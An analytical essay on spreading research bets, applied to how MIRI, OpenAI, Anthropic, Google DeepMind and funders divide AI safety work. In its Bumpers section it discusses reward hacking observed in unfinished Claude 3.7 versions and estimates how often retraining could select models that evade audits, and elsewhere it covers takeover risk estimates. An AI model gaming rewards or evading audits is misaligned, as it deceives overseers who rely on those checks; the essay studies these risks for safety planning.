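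*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated an earlier version of these simulations with a wider range of settings. It found that limiting communication helps only when the problem is hard, with few researchers, little data in each round and treatments that are nearly equally good. With ten researchers and 1,000 patients each, the ring's advantage falls below two percentage points when the new treatment works 51% of the time, and it disappears at 52.5%. At that point, only about 5% of batches make the better treatment look worse.

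Limited communication is also slow. In groups of 100 with the original gap of 0.1 percentage points, the ring always found the better treatment, and the fully connected group found it in 99.1% of runs. But the ring took 1,977 rounds on average and the fully connected group took 20, and few fields would wait about a hundred times longer to raise the success rate by 0.9 percentage points.

Rosenstock and colleagues never found a setting of this model in which the ring did worse at finding the better treatment, so they didn't overturn Zollman's explanation of how a field can go wrong. The effect may also occur in difficult research, since misleading results are most dangerous in a small field with scarce and ambiguous data. But Rosenstock and colleagues think there are better remedies than hiding data from people who have too little of it. Some researchers could keep testing the option that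 looks worse, or the field could require more evidence before it accepts or rejects an option. In a related model, groups whose members often tried the apparently worse option did better when they shared more data.

Later work has made simple advice harder to give. In *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor*, Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) found errors in another well-known model that had seemed to show the benefit of dividing research among different strategies. They also doubt that researchers gain much by learning from each other when a problem is very complex. Zollman (2025) describes the relationship between networks and beliefs as quite complex, with only a few general lessons. The safest of those for a planner is that a field should not abandon an approach because of one study, however good it looks, if nobody will be left to notice a mistake.

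### When can researchers leave variety to the field?

A researcher who specialises loses no output to switching between projects. If each of Kitcher's 20 chemists divided her time equally between the two methods and lost no output by switching, the field would have the equivalent of ten people on each method and a 69% chance of success. If switching reduced each chemist's output by a fifth, the chance would fall to 64%. It is therefore better for ten people to commit to each method, provided that the field does divide this way.

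A field may leave some plans untried if its researchers can't see what the others are doing. If six laboratories choose separately among three vaccines, each with a 70% chance of picking the favourite and a 15% chance of picking each of the others, there is a 64% chance that at least one vaccine gets no laboratory. A public list of current projects would let the last laboratory to choose see the gap. Somebody also has to look for approaches that aren't on any list, a task most of these models leave out because they start with a fixed set. *A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2014) points out that thinking up new theories draws on the same labour as developing old ones, so a field that spends all its effort on existing approaches will eventually run out of alternatives.

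A researcher who sees a gap in a field may not be able to fill it. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues that institutions inside and outside science, as well as an invisible hand, affect how research is divided. Funders are the most obvious example. Suppose that five funders each have a 20% chance of supporting an unusual proposal. If they judge independently, there is a 67% chance that at least one supports it. If they all follow the same few advisers, the chance is only 20%, the same as with one funder. Some Alzheimer's researchers complained of this problem when they said that supporters of the amyloid hypothesis controlled both grants and journals. One remedy is for a funder to draw lots among proposals that pass a basic check, so that unpopular ones have some chance.

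The field also has to learn about failures. Dasgupta and Maskin note that historians usually record independent successes but not the people who tried to solve the same problem and failed. Suppose an approach has a 50% chance of being sound, and a sound approach succeeds in 60% of attempts. After two laboratories have failed, the chance that it is sound falls to 14%, and a third attempt has only an 8% chance of success. If the first two don't report their failures, the third laboratory still expects a 30% chance of success and may choose this approach over an untried one.

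Publishing a failed experiment can also lead researchers to abandon a good approach, as Palmer's study nearly did. A report is much more useful if it explains exactly what the laboratory tried, since another researcher can then see that a different stain might give a different answer. Paying researchers to repeat important failed experiments also helps, because the priority rule gives them little reason to do so otherwise.

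These conditions are easier to meet in a large field with many funders than in a small one. If a field has only five researchers, one person changing her mind can leave an approach with no one working on it, and a method that needs eight people can't reach its full chance of success even if all five work on it. Those five may do better to coordinate directly, or to agree that each will learn enough about a second approach to take it over.

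### What committed researchers can't see

Chamberlin warned that someone who spends years on one approach may stop judging it fairly. Having other researchers who favour other approaches only partly solves this. The people who know most about an approach are usually the most attached to it, so researchers may still know too little about how well each approach is going, even if the field is pursuing all of them.

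If a vaccine has a 40% chance of working and an early test is right 80% of the time, a promising result from an unbiased team raises the chance to 73%. A team attached to the vaccine might repeat disappointing experiments until one looks better, and so report promising results for 95% of vaccines that work and 60% of those that don't. Its promising report raises the chance only to 51%. A funder who believes the report will put too much money into the vaccine, and one who knows about the bias will learn little from the report.

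Zollman's stubborn researchers don't have this fault. They start with strong opinions, but they record every result honestly and give it its proper weight, so enough evidence eventually changes their minds. His simulations therefore support persisting with an unpopular approach, but not misreporting its progress. In *Let's not agree to disagree*, Santana argues that a field can get at least part of the benefit of stubbornness in other ways, with fewer drawbacks, and that if stubbornness is valuable, it still involves a willingness to change one's mind.

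Kitcher's distinction between believing in an approach and pursuing it suggests one way to keep that willingness. A researcher who says from the start that her approach is probably worse, and that she works on it because too few others do, has less to defend when a test goes badly. But she may find it harder to stay motivated for ten years or to persuade a funder. People who join an unpopular approach are often those who believe in it most, so a field can't expect many of its members to be this detached.

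The field can instead ask someone else to judge. A team working on a rival vaccine could choose the test and analyse the results, but it might be biased the other way, so a neutral laboratory would be better if one has the skill. Researchers who move between approaches can also compare them in ways that specialists can't, which is a good reason for a field to have a few people who hold several plans even if most hold one. Priestley's attachment to phlogiston did chemistry little harm because other chemists could test his claims and pursue their own ideas. It would have done much more harm if he had decided which of their experiments got funded.

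## How have AI safety organisations spread or concentrated their bets?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit founded in 2000, is one of the oldest organisations working on AI alignment, and it has changed its main bet several times. Its founders first wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, decided this was wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. According to its chief executive (Bourgon, 2024, *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*), MIRI mostly built communities of people interested in the risks from AI from about 2006 to 2012. In 2013 it moved to *agent foundations*, mathematical research on how an ideal reasoner would form beliefs and make decisions.

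*MIRI posts its technical research agenda* quotes the argument for starting with theory, which was that some of this research could begin at once and would make aligned systems easier to design later. In 2017 MIRI moved most of its effort to a second programme, which needed more engineering. The researchers wanted to find new foundations for AI that did not rely on *gradient descent*, the method used to train almost all current systems by making many small adjustments to the numbers inside a network. They hoped a system built on such foundations would be easier to understand and align.

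### A research programme that failed

In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), executive director Nate Soares wrote that the new programme had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky believed in it enough to keep it as their main work. They thought the field was working to a deadline, and progress had been too slow.

Soares did not know whether his team had done the work badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. The team should try again if it had worked badly, but stop if the theory was wrong. MIRI therefore divided its staff. Some tried to rescue the programme, some explored other ideas, and some left. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) explained that the organisation had decided to share less of its research by default, so outsiders could not help much with the diagnosis.

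The failed programme was MIRI's largest but never its only one. In 2020 its researchers also published a new way to describe an agent without first fixing the boundary between the agent and its surroundings, and a theory of reasoning for cases where the hypotheses under consideration may all be wrong. MIRI also considered hosting a more diverse portfolio of projects.

MIRI's leaders were also pessimistic about most other alignment proposals, so they saw less to gain from backing several of them. If ten independent approaches each had a 1% chance of working, there would be almost a 10% chance that at least one works. But Bourgon writes that MIRI saw most of the field as working on side issues or assuming away the main difficulties. Approaches that avoid the same difficulty will probably fail together, so on this view adding more of them would barely help.

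### MIRI's move into policy

After two years of looking for better plans, MIRI made policy its main aim in 2023. It wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. It had become less hopeful about technical solutions, while politicians and the public had responded to warnings about extinction better than it expected. Bourgon thought policy was very unlikely to succeed, but that every other plan he knew of was even less likely. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) explained the change by saying that alignment research, including its own, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster".

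The policy bet gave the field some variety because it depends on politics, whereas most of the field's other bets depend on technical success. It also supports the technical work, because a halt would give researchers more time. But under MIRI's plan, somebody would still have to work out alignment during the halt. Soares and Yudkowsky thought people should first find ways to make themselves more intelligent and leave the problem to their smarter successors.

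One person at MIRI added a dissenting note to Bourgon's update. The dissenter agreed that a push on policy could help in the short term, but thought that MIRI was better at research. They wanted it to do more experiments, particularly on questions that regulators need answered, such as how to measure whether a system is safe. They also expected more from persuading AI companies and scientists over the next one to three years than from new laws. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum worried that MIRI would gain little political influence and would put people off technical research.

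MIRI has since moved most of its effort to communications and governance. Its agent foundations team left in June 2024 to work independently. MIRI (2025) described a main team for each of the two areas and only a small amount of in-house alignment research. Its projected budget for 2026 was about $8 million, with $3.2 million for outreach, $2.6 million for operations and $2.3 million for research, a category that includes most of the governance work.

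The clearest result so far is attention. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, reached seventh place on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, and MIRI reports that several members of Congress said the book had influenced their thinking. MIRI thought it was too early to judge the book's effect. Its goal is an international agreement, which readers alone can't bring about. In 2026 MIRI has been publishing policy memos and running a news channel called AI StopWatch.

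MIRI's dependence on donors could have kept it on its old approach. In 2024 it did not know how many of the donors who had supported its alignment research would also fund public campaigning. Large gifts in 2020 and 2021 had left it with about two years of reserves, which paid for its search for a new strategy and gave it time to find out. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that its first fundraiser in six years raised $3.4 million, against a goal of $6 million. An anonymous donor later gave $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. Together these sums roughly tripled its reserves. About 195 of the fundraiser's 350 donors were new, but returning donors gave 62% of the money, which means that many of the old supporters had accepted the change.

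### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI concentrated on a single goal, building an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person and then running it on vast amounts of computing power. In July 2023 it set up the Superalignment team to do this, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and its head of alignment Jan Leike. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) argues that developers relied on human supervision to align their models, and that people won't be able to supervise systems much smarter than they are. OpenAI wanted to solve the main technical problems of aligning such systems within four years.

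The company called the team its "chief basic research bet", though it kept other teams working on the safety of its current products. Within the team, researchers would use AI to help people judge difficult work, study how models apply what they learn to tasks nobody can check, search automatically for bad behaviour and its internal causes, and deliberately train misaligned models to see whether their tests detected them. But most of these techniques were parts of one plan. The team needed both a training method that worked and a way to confirm that it had, so success with one could not make up for failure with the other.

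OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) quotes a source as saying that nobody had explained how to calculate this. The promise could have meant 20% each year or 5% each year. It also didn't cover computing power secured later, so if OpenAI's total doubled every year, 20% of the 2023 amount would be only 2.5% of the total three years later.

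About half a dozen unnamed sources told Kahn that the team never received anything close to 20%. They said it got much less in the regular budget, which OpenAI revised every quarter, and that managers routinely refused its requests for more. Most said the shortage worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever joined the board's failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then stopped working at the company. One said the team had been short from the beginning. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

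The team published some research, including the first experiments on weak-to-strong generalisation in December 2023, but a source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI broke up the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Goldman (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that their work would become part of the company's wider research. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that the company would put more emphasis on testing the models it was developing than on theoretical approaches to making future ones safe.

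Within weeks, OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee led by Altman (Morris, 2024, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*). But researchers kept leaving, and by August Fortune (2024) had named eight more, including the co-founder John Schulman.

None of this is good evidence against automated alignment research, because if Kahn's sources are right, OpenAI never tried it on the scale it had planned. The company failed to protect the bet, because the team depended on a budget that managers could cut every three months and on Sutskever, whom Kahn's sources described as its only member with enough influence to argue for more resources. A director who wants a long-term hedge to survive needs to set aside resources that managers can't easily divert to the next urgent product.

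Work on the approach has continued since the team ended. Leike joined Anthropic, a rival company, later in May 2024 to continue similar work. OpenAI now plans to automate AI research in general. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it reported that it had built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks under human direction, and that it aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Such a system could work on alignment, but it could equally be used to make models more capable.

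### Anthropic's portfolio

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, started from uncertainty about how hard alignment would be. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three scenarios and what the company would do in each.

| Scenario | How hard is alignment? | What Anthropic planned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing techniques are largely sufficient | Speed up beneficial uses, reduce present harms, perhaps help policymakers with wider effects on society |
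| Intermediate | Catastrophe is possible, but enough research can prevent it | Identify the risks, find safe ways to train powerful systems and spread them to others |
| Pessimistic | Nobody can control a system much more capable than people | Collect evidence that safety techniques fail, raise the alarm and help to stop dangerous development |

Anthropic suggested that in a scenario just short of the pessimistic one, AI progress should halt while everyone worked on safety. It aimed most of its research at the intermediate scenarios, where it expected research to make the most difference. In 2023 its portfolio covered six areas, including ways to help people supervise AI on difficult tasks, training that rewards how a model reaches an answer, and small models that researchers deliberately make deceptive to study them.

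One of Anthropic's research areas was *mechanistic interpretability*, the attempt to work out the step-by-step calculations inside a model. The company called this a "big, risky bet". It needed a way to look inside models because a model that hides its goals may pass even very hard tests, so good results would be consistent with both the best scenario and the worst.

Some invented numbers show how awkward this is. Suppose that the optimistic scenario has a 30% chance, the intermediate one 50% and the pessimistic one 20%. A new model has a 95% chance of passing all its tests in the optimistic scenario, 40% in the intermediate one, and 80% in the pessimistic one, where it is good at hiding problems. If the model passes, Anthropic would have to raise its estimate for the optimistic scenario to 44%, but also its estimate for the pessimistic one to 25%. To tell those two scenarios apart, it would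 need a test that a deceptive model finds hard to pass.

Almost all of this research also depends on access to the most capable models. Anthropic argued that it had to build its own because the worst problems might appear only in such models and some safety methods work only on them. It acknowledged that this could speed up the technology it was worried about. So although its research was varied, the company had made one large commitment to stay close to the front of AI development, which would do harm in the pessimistic scenario.

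### Bumpers

In 2025 Anthropic's alignment researchers published a more specific plan for the intermediate scenarios. *Putting up Bumpers* compares the plan to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. The plan is for early systems that are about as capable as human experts in some important fields, and it assumes that nobody will understand alignment well enough by then to get it right the first time.

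Developers would train a model with existing methods and then audit it in many ways in parallel. If an audit found signs of misalignment, they would look for the cause, go back to an earlier stage of training, change something and try again. They would repeat this, one attempt at a time, until a model passed, then release it gradually and keep watching for problems. If attempts kept failing in the same way, they would change plans and explain as well as they could why alignment looked so hard.

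In a small example from the essay, tests on unfinished versions of Claude 3.7 showed *reward hacking*, where a model finds a way to score well on a task without really doing it. Anthropic adjusted the training, which partly fixed the problem.

The plan assumes that the usual training methods can produce an aligned model, though perhaps not every time. It also assumes that some known technique can reveal a dangerously misaligned model before it does irreversible harm, and that alignment theory won't advance quickly enough for researchers to predict which attempts will succeed. MIRI had reached the same conclusion about theory, but it decided that the world should stop building such systems, whereas Anthropic's researchers thought they could manage by trial and error.

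Anthropic acknowledges that when developers discard models that fail the audits and retry until one passes, they may be selecting for models that can evade the audits. The table below shows how large this risk could be, measured as the chance that the first model to pass every audit is misaligned. It assumes that there are six audits, that each misses 30% of misaligned models but never rejects an aligned one, and that developers learn nothing between attempts.

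| Share of attempts that produce an aligned model | Audits fail independently | 5% of misaligned models evade every audit |
|---|---|---|
| One in two | 0.07% | 4.8% |
| One in twenty | 1.4% | 49% |

In the worst case, the developers discard about nine models on average and then have an even chance of accepting a misaligned one. The result is worse than in the case above it, even though the audits are no worse, because aligned models are so rare that a model that passes is about as likely to be misaligned and good at evading audits as to be aligned.

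Developers who find the real cause of a problem should do better than this, because their later attempts are more likely to succeed. If they only train away the symptom, they may do worse. Anthropic thought it plausible that developers with a full set of excellent audits could repeat the process thousands of times, but that with two or three audits even a handful of attempts could end badly. It expected about half a dozen audits to be enough, as long as no model could evade them all. That condition is hard to confirm, and Sheshadri and colleagues later found that nearly all their auditing tools did badly on the same group of models.

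The essay recommends that one group of researchers deliberately build misaligned models and try to get them past the audits. If any get through, the audits need work, but if none do, that is only weak evidence of safety, because the group can't try every kind of misaligned model. The essay predicts that the whole method will become less reliable once systems reason much better than people. The method also depends on competitors and regulators allowing developers enough time for the retries.

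### Has Anthropic prepared for the pessimistic scenario?

In 2023 Anthropic planned to promise publicly that it would develop models beyond a certain level only if it could meet safety standards, and it made such a promise later that year in its Responsible Scaling Policy. This promise prepared Anthropic for a pessimistic scenario better than any other part of its strategy, because it set in advance when the company would stop.

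In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. One argument for the change is that stopping alone achieves little if a less careful company carries on. But a company is most tempted to cut corners in a close race, so the new policy removes the promise when it would have been most useful.

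Seven months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, the industry to coordinate its pace, and countries to cooperate. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Its report *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says it had also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks in August.

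The call to slow down resembles what Anthropic said in 2023 it would do if the situation were just short of the pessimistic scenario. It doesn't mean Anthropic thinks it is in that scenario, since slowing down also makes sense if alignment is solvable but takes time, and Bumpers also takes time. Anthropic has kept releasing new models, including Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay.

The two changes are consistent if Anthropic believes that everybody should slow down, but only together. But its plan for the pessimistic scenario then depends on other companies and governments. Under the 2023 document, the company should act as though it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it has enough evidence that it isn't. The document gives no test result that would settle this, so outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic is following the advice.

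### Google DeepMind

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, the April 2025 Google DeepMind plan that MichaelDickens criticised for its long chain of assumptions, describes two lines of defence against misalignment. First, researchers try to train an aligned model, partly by using AI to help people judge its work. As a hedge, the company also treats the model as a possible threat and limits what it can do. This second defence is supposed to work even if the first has failed without anyone noticing.

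The laboratory's interpretability researchers changed direction at about the same time. They had put a lot of work into *sparse autoencoders*, tools that split a model's internal activity into many features in the hope that each one matches something a person can name. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether these tools helped with a practical task, spotting harmful intent in users' requests, especially requests unlike those used to train the detector.

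The team compared detectors built from sparse autoencoders with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that takes little compute and is trained directly on the model's internal activity. The probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar requests, and the autoencoder detectors did worse. Training the autoencoders on conversations closed only about half the gap. The team decided to do much less basic research on sparse autoencoders, though it kept them as a tool, and suggested that the field had invested too much in them.

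The test took few resources and compared sparse autoencoders, the favoured method, with a simple probe, which is how staged selection should work. But the task suited a probe, since the researchers already knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples. An auditor who doesn't know what is wrong with a model has no labels to train on. Smith and colleagues found sparse autoencoders fairly helpful for noticing faults in a dataset, and Anthropic cites its own auditing study, in which a closely related method helped to reveal facts about a model that ordinary testing missed. The test results are therefore a good reason for a team to move some of its effort elsewhere, but a much weaker reason for the whole field to abandon the method.

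Neel Nanda and colleagues moved further away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), choosing instead to pick a safety problem and use whatever method solves it. This spreads the team's effort over more methods but makes a very large success less likely, because a full understanding of how models work could help with problems nobody has thought of yet.

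### A bet the companies share

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have chosen different mixtures of techniques, but each has planned to use AI to do much of the alignment research. This was the whole purpose of OpenAI's Superalignment project. Anthropic's Bumpers approach is meant to align the first automated researchers so that they can help align more capable systems. MichaelDickens found four conditions in Google DeepMind's plan that concern using AI for alignment research.

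The three companies' plans could therefore fail together. For example, AI might become good at making models more capable before it becomes good at alignment, which is harder to check, or the automated researchers might be slightly misaligned in a way that nobody notices. Because the companies train and audit these systems differently, they have some protection against the second problem but almost none against the first. MIRI's push for a halt doesn't depend on automated researchers, though it could fail for political reasons.

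### What the funders chose

Funders can back approaches that no company would choose for itself. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for technical AI safety research in 21 areas, from attacks on models and signs of deception to theoretical work on when people can trust an AI system. It expected to spend about $40 million over five months. Divided equally, that would give each area about $1.9 million, which could support several small academic teams but is less than a quarter of MIRI's budget for one year.

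The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, started the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, companies and charities. It offered grants of up to £1 million in around ten areas, including cryptography, game theory, learning theory and cognitive science. Many researchers in these subjects had never worked on alignment, so the project could bring in people not already attached to the usual approaches. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and the institute had chosen its first 60 projects. It is too early to know the results.

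Neither funder tried to divide its money equally. Open Philanthropy marked the areas it was most interested in, and both funders chose among the proposals researchers sent in. A list of areas can therefore look more varied than the resulting grants. If most of the good proposals concern two or three popular methods, a funder has to accept weaker proposals on other methods, let its portfolio become concentrated, or pay people to develop the missing proposals, which takes longer.

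The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another supporter of AI safety work, instead offered MIRI $1.6 million on condition that other donors gave the same amount. A matching grant leaves part of the funding decision to a larger group of people, and it can bring in money that MIRI would not otherwise have received. But other donors may take the offer as a sign that MIRI deserves support, in which case their judgements are no longer independent of the fund's.

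Some of these portfolios share funders. Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, also gave MIRI the $10 million that did most to secure its new strategy. Anthropic and OpenAI both support the Alignment Project. One donor can fund both technical research and a campaign to halt AI development, as a hedge against being wrong about either. But if Moskovitz lost interest in AI safety, or his fortune shrank, both efforts would lose funding in the same year.

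## How should an AI safety organisation divide its effort?

Suppose an organisation has twelve alignment researchers and sees three independent approaches. The first has a 50% chance of being viable, which means that it would succeed if enough people worked on it. The second has a 30% chance and the third a 10% chance. With n researchers, an approach succeeds with probability

viability × (1 − e^(−n/4))

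so each extra researcher closes about 22% of the remaining gap.

| First approach | Second approach | Third approach | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 47.5% |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 48.1% |
| 7 | 4 | 1 | 53.5% |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 54.0% |

Eight and four is the best split. The even split is barely better than putting everyone on the first approach, because it puts four people on the third, which probably can't work. Moving one person from the first approach to the third loses 1.6 percentage points and gains only about 1.0. The move would be worthwhile if the third approach had a viability above about 15%, or if the organisation had at least 16 researchers. An organisation with four researchers or fewer should put them all on the first approach.

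Splitting also protects the director against misjudging the odds. If she has the odds of the first two approaches the wrong way round, putting everyone on the first gives a 28.5% chance of success, while an eight-four split gives 49%.

A minimum team size can change the best way to divide the staff. If teams of fewer than five achieve nothing, the even split has no chance of success, and the best choice is teams of seven and five, with a 53.9% chance. If the minimum is seven, the organisation can staff only one team, and its chance falls back to 47.5%.

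Now suppose the first two approaches both assume that today's training methods will still work on much more capable systems, which has a 60% chance of being true. Each approach's overall odds stay the same, but both fail if the assumption is false. Assigning eight researchers to the first and four to the second then gives a 48.5% chance of success, only one percentage point better than assigning all twelve to the first. The best split is nine, two and one, at 48.9%. The third approach is now worth assigning a researcher to, even though its own odds have not improved, because it can succeed if the assumption is false.

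The director should also count researchers outside her organisation. If another laboratory already has twelve researchers on the first approach and shares its results, she should put nobody on it, nine people on the second and three on the third. The two organisations then have a combined 63.6% chance of success, compared with 59.2% if she keeps her split of eight and four.

These calculations take the approaches and their odds as given. People who work on AI safety disagree about both, and some doubt that an organisation should think in terms of separate approaches.

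### Publishing a plan

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish their plans for alignment, leaving sensitive details vague if necessary. Their colleague Rob Bensinger wrote up the challenge. OpenAI had recently published its own plan, which was to use AI systems that were not fully aligned to help align others. Yudkowsky and Soares disagreed with that plan but praised OpenAI for publishing it. Yudkowsky had the impression that neither Anthropic nor DeepMind had a plan.

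They did not expect events to follow any plan closely, but they argued that writing one makes a laboratory put its crucial assumptions in one place, where people can notice contradictions and see what has to change when new information arrives. They also suggested that a plan could branch where a laboratory expected to settle an important uncertainty later. For example, a laboratory might rely on audits if it can show that they catch deceptive models, and stop training larger models if it can't. A contingency plan like this requires much less work than a second research team.

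One commenter doubted that Anthropic and DeepMind had thought so little about strategy, and thought it more likely that their staff disagreed or had never written a clear document. But outsiders can't check an unwritten plan. Both laboratories have since published plans, which let MichaelDickens look for the weak conditions in Google DeepMind's.

A well-known plan can also narrow the range of ideas people consider. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to have had this in mind when they asked readers to write their own assessments of OpenAI's plan before MIRI published its opinion. They hoped this would show whether the field could find the important criticisms without them.

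Others want the whole field to adopt one central plan and keep revising it. Their best argument is that organisations can do good work on separate parts of the problem and still leave a necessary step that nobody is working on. If one laboratory found a training method that reliably produced aligned systems, for example, somebody would still have to make every other developer use it. A shared plan would reveal missing steps like this, and a funder could then pay someone to work on them.

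The danger of a central plan is that it may be mistaken and everyone will be relying on it. Supporters answer that the plan can include alternatives, and could even tell people to explore widely for the next two years. This answer works if the plan lists who is trying what and which steps nobody has taken on. It is weaker if funders use the plan to decide which work to support, because an approach that doesn't fit would lose support from all of them at once.

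### Research that needs convenient assumptions

MIRI staff have also warned against research that helps only if the problem turns out to be easier than they expect. They think nearly everyone working full-time on alignment assumes, for instance, that the first very powerful systems will be safe by default. They would prefer more long shots that would help a lot if the problem is as hard as they expect. They accept that both kinds of research should get some effort, but think the field has almost entirely chosen the first.

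Suppose alignment has a 20% chance of being easy. One approach has a 40% chance of working if alignment is easy and no chance if it is hard. Another has a 10% chance either way. Overall, the first has an 8% chance of working and the second has a 10% chance. The difference in value is much larger, because other people may solve an easy problem without the organisation's help. If they would solve an easy problem 70% of the time and a hard one 5% of the time, the first approach adds 2.4 percentage points to the chance of a good outcome and the second adds 8.2.

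The best reply is that the second approach may have almost no chance of working. If its chance is below about 3%, the first is better despite its convenient assumption. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* makes a similar case with the card game Magic. A losing player knows that most draws won't save her, but she keeps looking for the ones that would. The post also warns that this attitude could encourage people to assume "comfortable improbabilities".

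### A playbook of separate measures

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, prefers to think of a "playbook" rather than a plan, because a plan suggests to him that people will almost certainly fail unless they achieve several difficult things. He thinks there is a reasonable chance of avoiding disaster even if the field makes little further progress, so he looks for measures that each improve the odds. Even partial success with a measure should help a little, with greater success helping more, and the measure should still be useful if people neglect the others.

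He lists four measures:

- alignment research
- standards for AI companies, with monitoring
- a successful AI company that is more careful than its competitors
- security good enough to stop people stealing powerful models

Standards are an example of what he means by partial success. A voluntary standard that companies can partly evade would still embarrass those that ignored it. If it worked well, a government might later adopt and enforce it.

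The choice between a playbook and a plan depends on whether the measures' benefits add up or all the measures have to work. If the benefits add up, each person can choose the measure she is best at, which is roughly Karnofsky's advice. If all four measures are necessary, improving the weakest matters most. Suppose three each have an 80% chance of success and the fourth has 10%, for an overall chance of about 5%. Raising the fourth to 30% would triple the overall chance to about 15%, while making one of the others certain would raise it only to 6.4%.

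Critics who think disaster is the default tend to see the problem in the second way, so they see a playbook as several ways to do a little better and still lose. Karnofsky replies that he can't see why they are so confident. But the benefits of his own measures may not simply add up, because one of them, a careful AI company, could also speed up a race. He calls such a company the trickiest item on his list and the one with the greatest potential for harm. He also disclosed that his wife is president of Anthropic.

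### Plans for different amounts of political will

An organisation doesn't control how much time governments and companies will allow for safety work, so *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts plans by how much political will they need and how much time they would provide.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
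| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | Its lead of 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside an AI company | Very little, with limited computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost none |

In Greenblatt's judgement, the risk of AI systems taking control is 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. He concluded that most effort should go into improving Plans C and D, which makes the staff and leaders of AI companies especially important. He thought that under Plan E, people should concentrate on increasing political will.

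A worse situation than the one you want may be much more likely, which is a reason to prepare for it. Suppose there is a 5% chance of getting the conditions for Plan A, and a year's work would reduce the risk under those conditions by 2 percentage points. The expected reduction is then 0.1 points. If there is a 40% chance of Plan D's conditions, and a year's work would reduce the risk there by 4 points, the expected reduction is 1.6 points.

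But political work can change which situation arises. On Greenblatt's figures, moving from Plan E to Plan A would reduce the risk by 68 percentage points, so a campaign that made this shift 2.5 percentage points more likely would reduce it by 1.7 points. Technical and political organisations disagree partly about whether they can make such a difference. An organisation of machine learning researchers with nobody who knows governments probably can't make one.

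### Plan A and its critics

Greenblatt and five other named authors also wrote the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a much more detailed plan that Axios' *First look* (2026) covered on 9 July. It presents its own "Plan A", which the group recommends but does not predict. In this scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, from 2030 to 2040.

Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains the agreement in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, find the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centres that each side could inspect. The project estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. AI would then improve under a limit that the two countries raised together. In the mid-2030s they would pause at systems about as capable as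 the best human experts, and use those systems to work on alignment inside closely guarded data centres.

*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* still describes very fast change, with an economy that roughly doubles every year and only 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s. The project decided against a slower pace because it doubts that the agreement would last. The nuclear deal with Iran held for barely two years, the hidden 1.5% of chips might produce a dangerous system after a decade or more, and better technology would eventually make secret projects easier. The project's modelling gives about a 50% chance that the agreement collapses or badly weakens before 2040.

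Many critics of Plan A reject its premise that superintelligence is coming soon. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who found the scenario so implausible that he wasn't sure where to start. Mowshowitz accepts that anyone who rejects the premise should oppose the plan, because slowing AI down would have real drawbacks, but he thinks they are wrong to reject it. An organisation can prepare without settling this argument. Developing ways to inspect data centres costs far less than signing the treaty, and governments don't have to use them.

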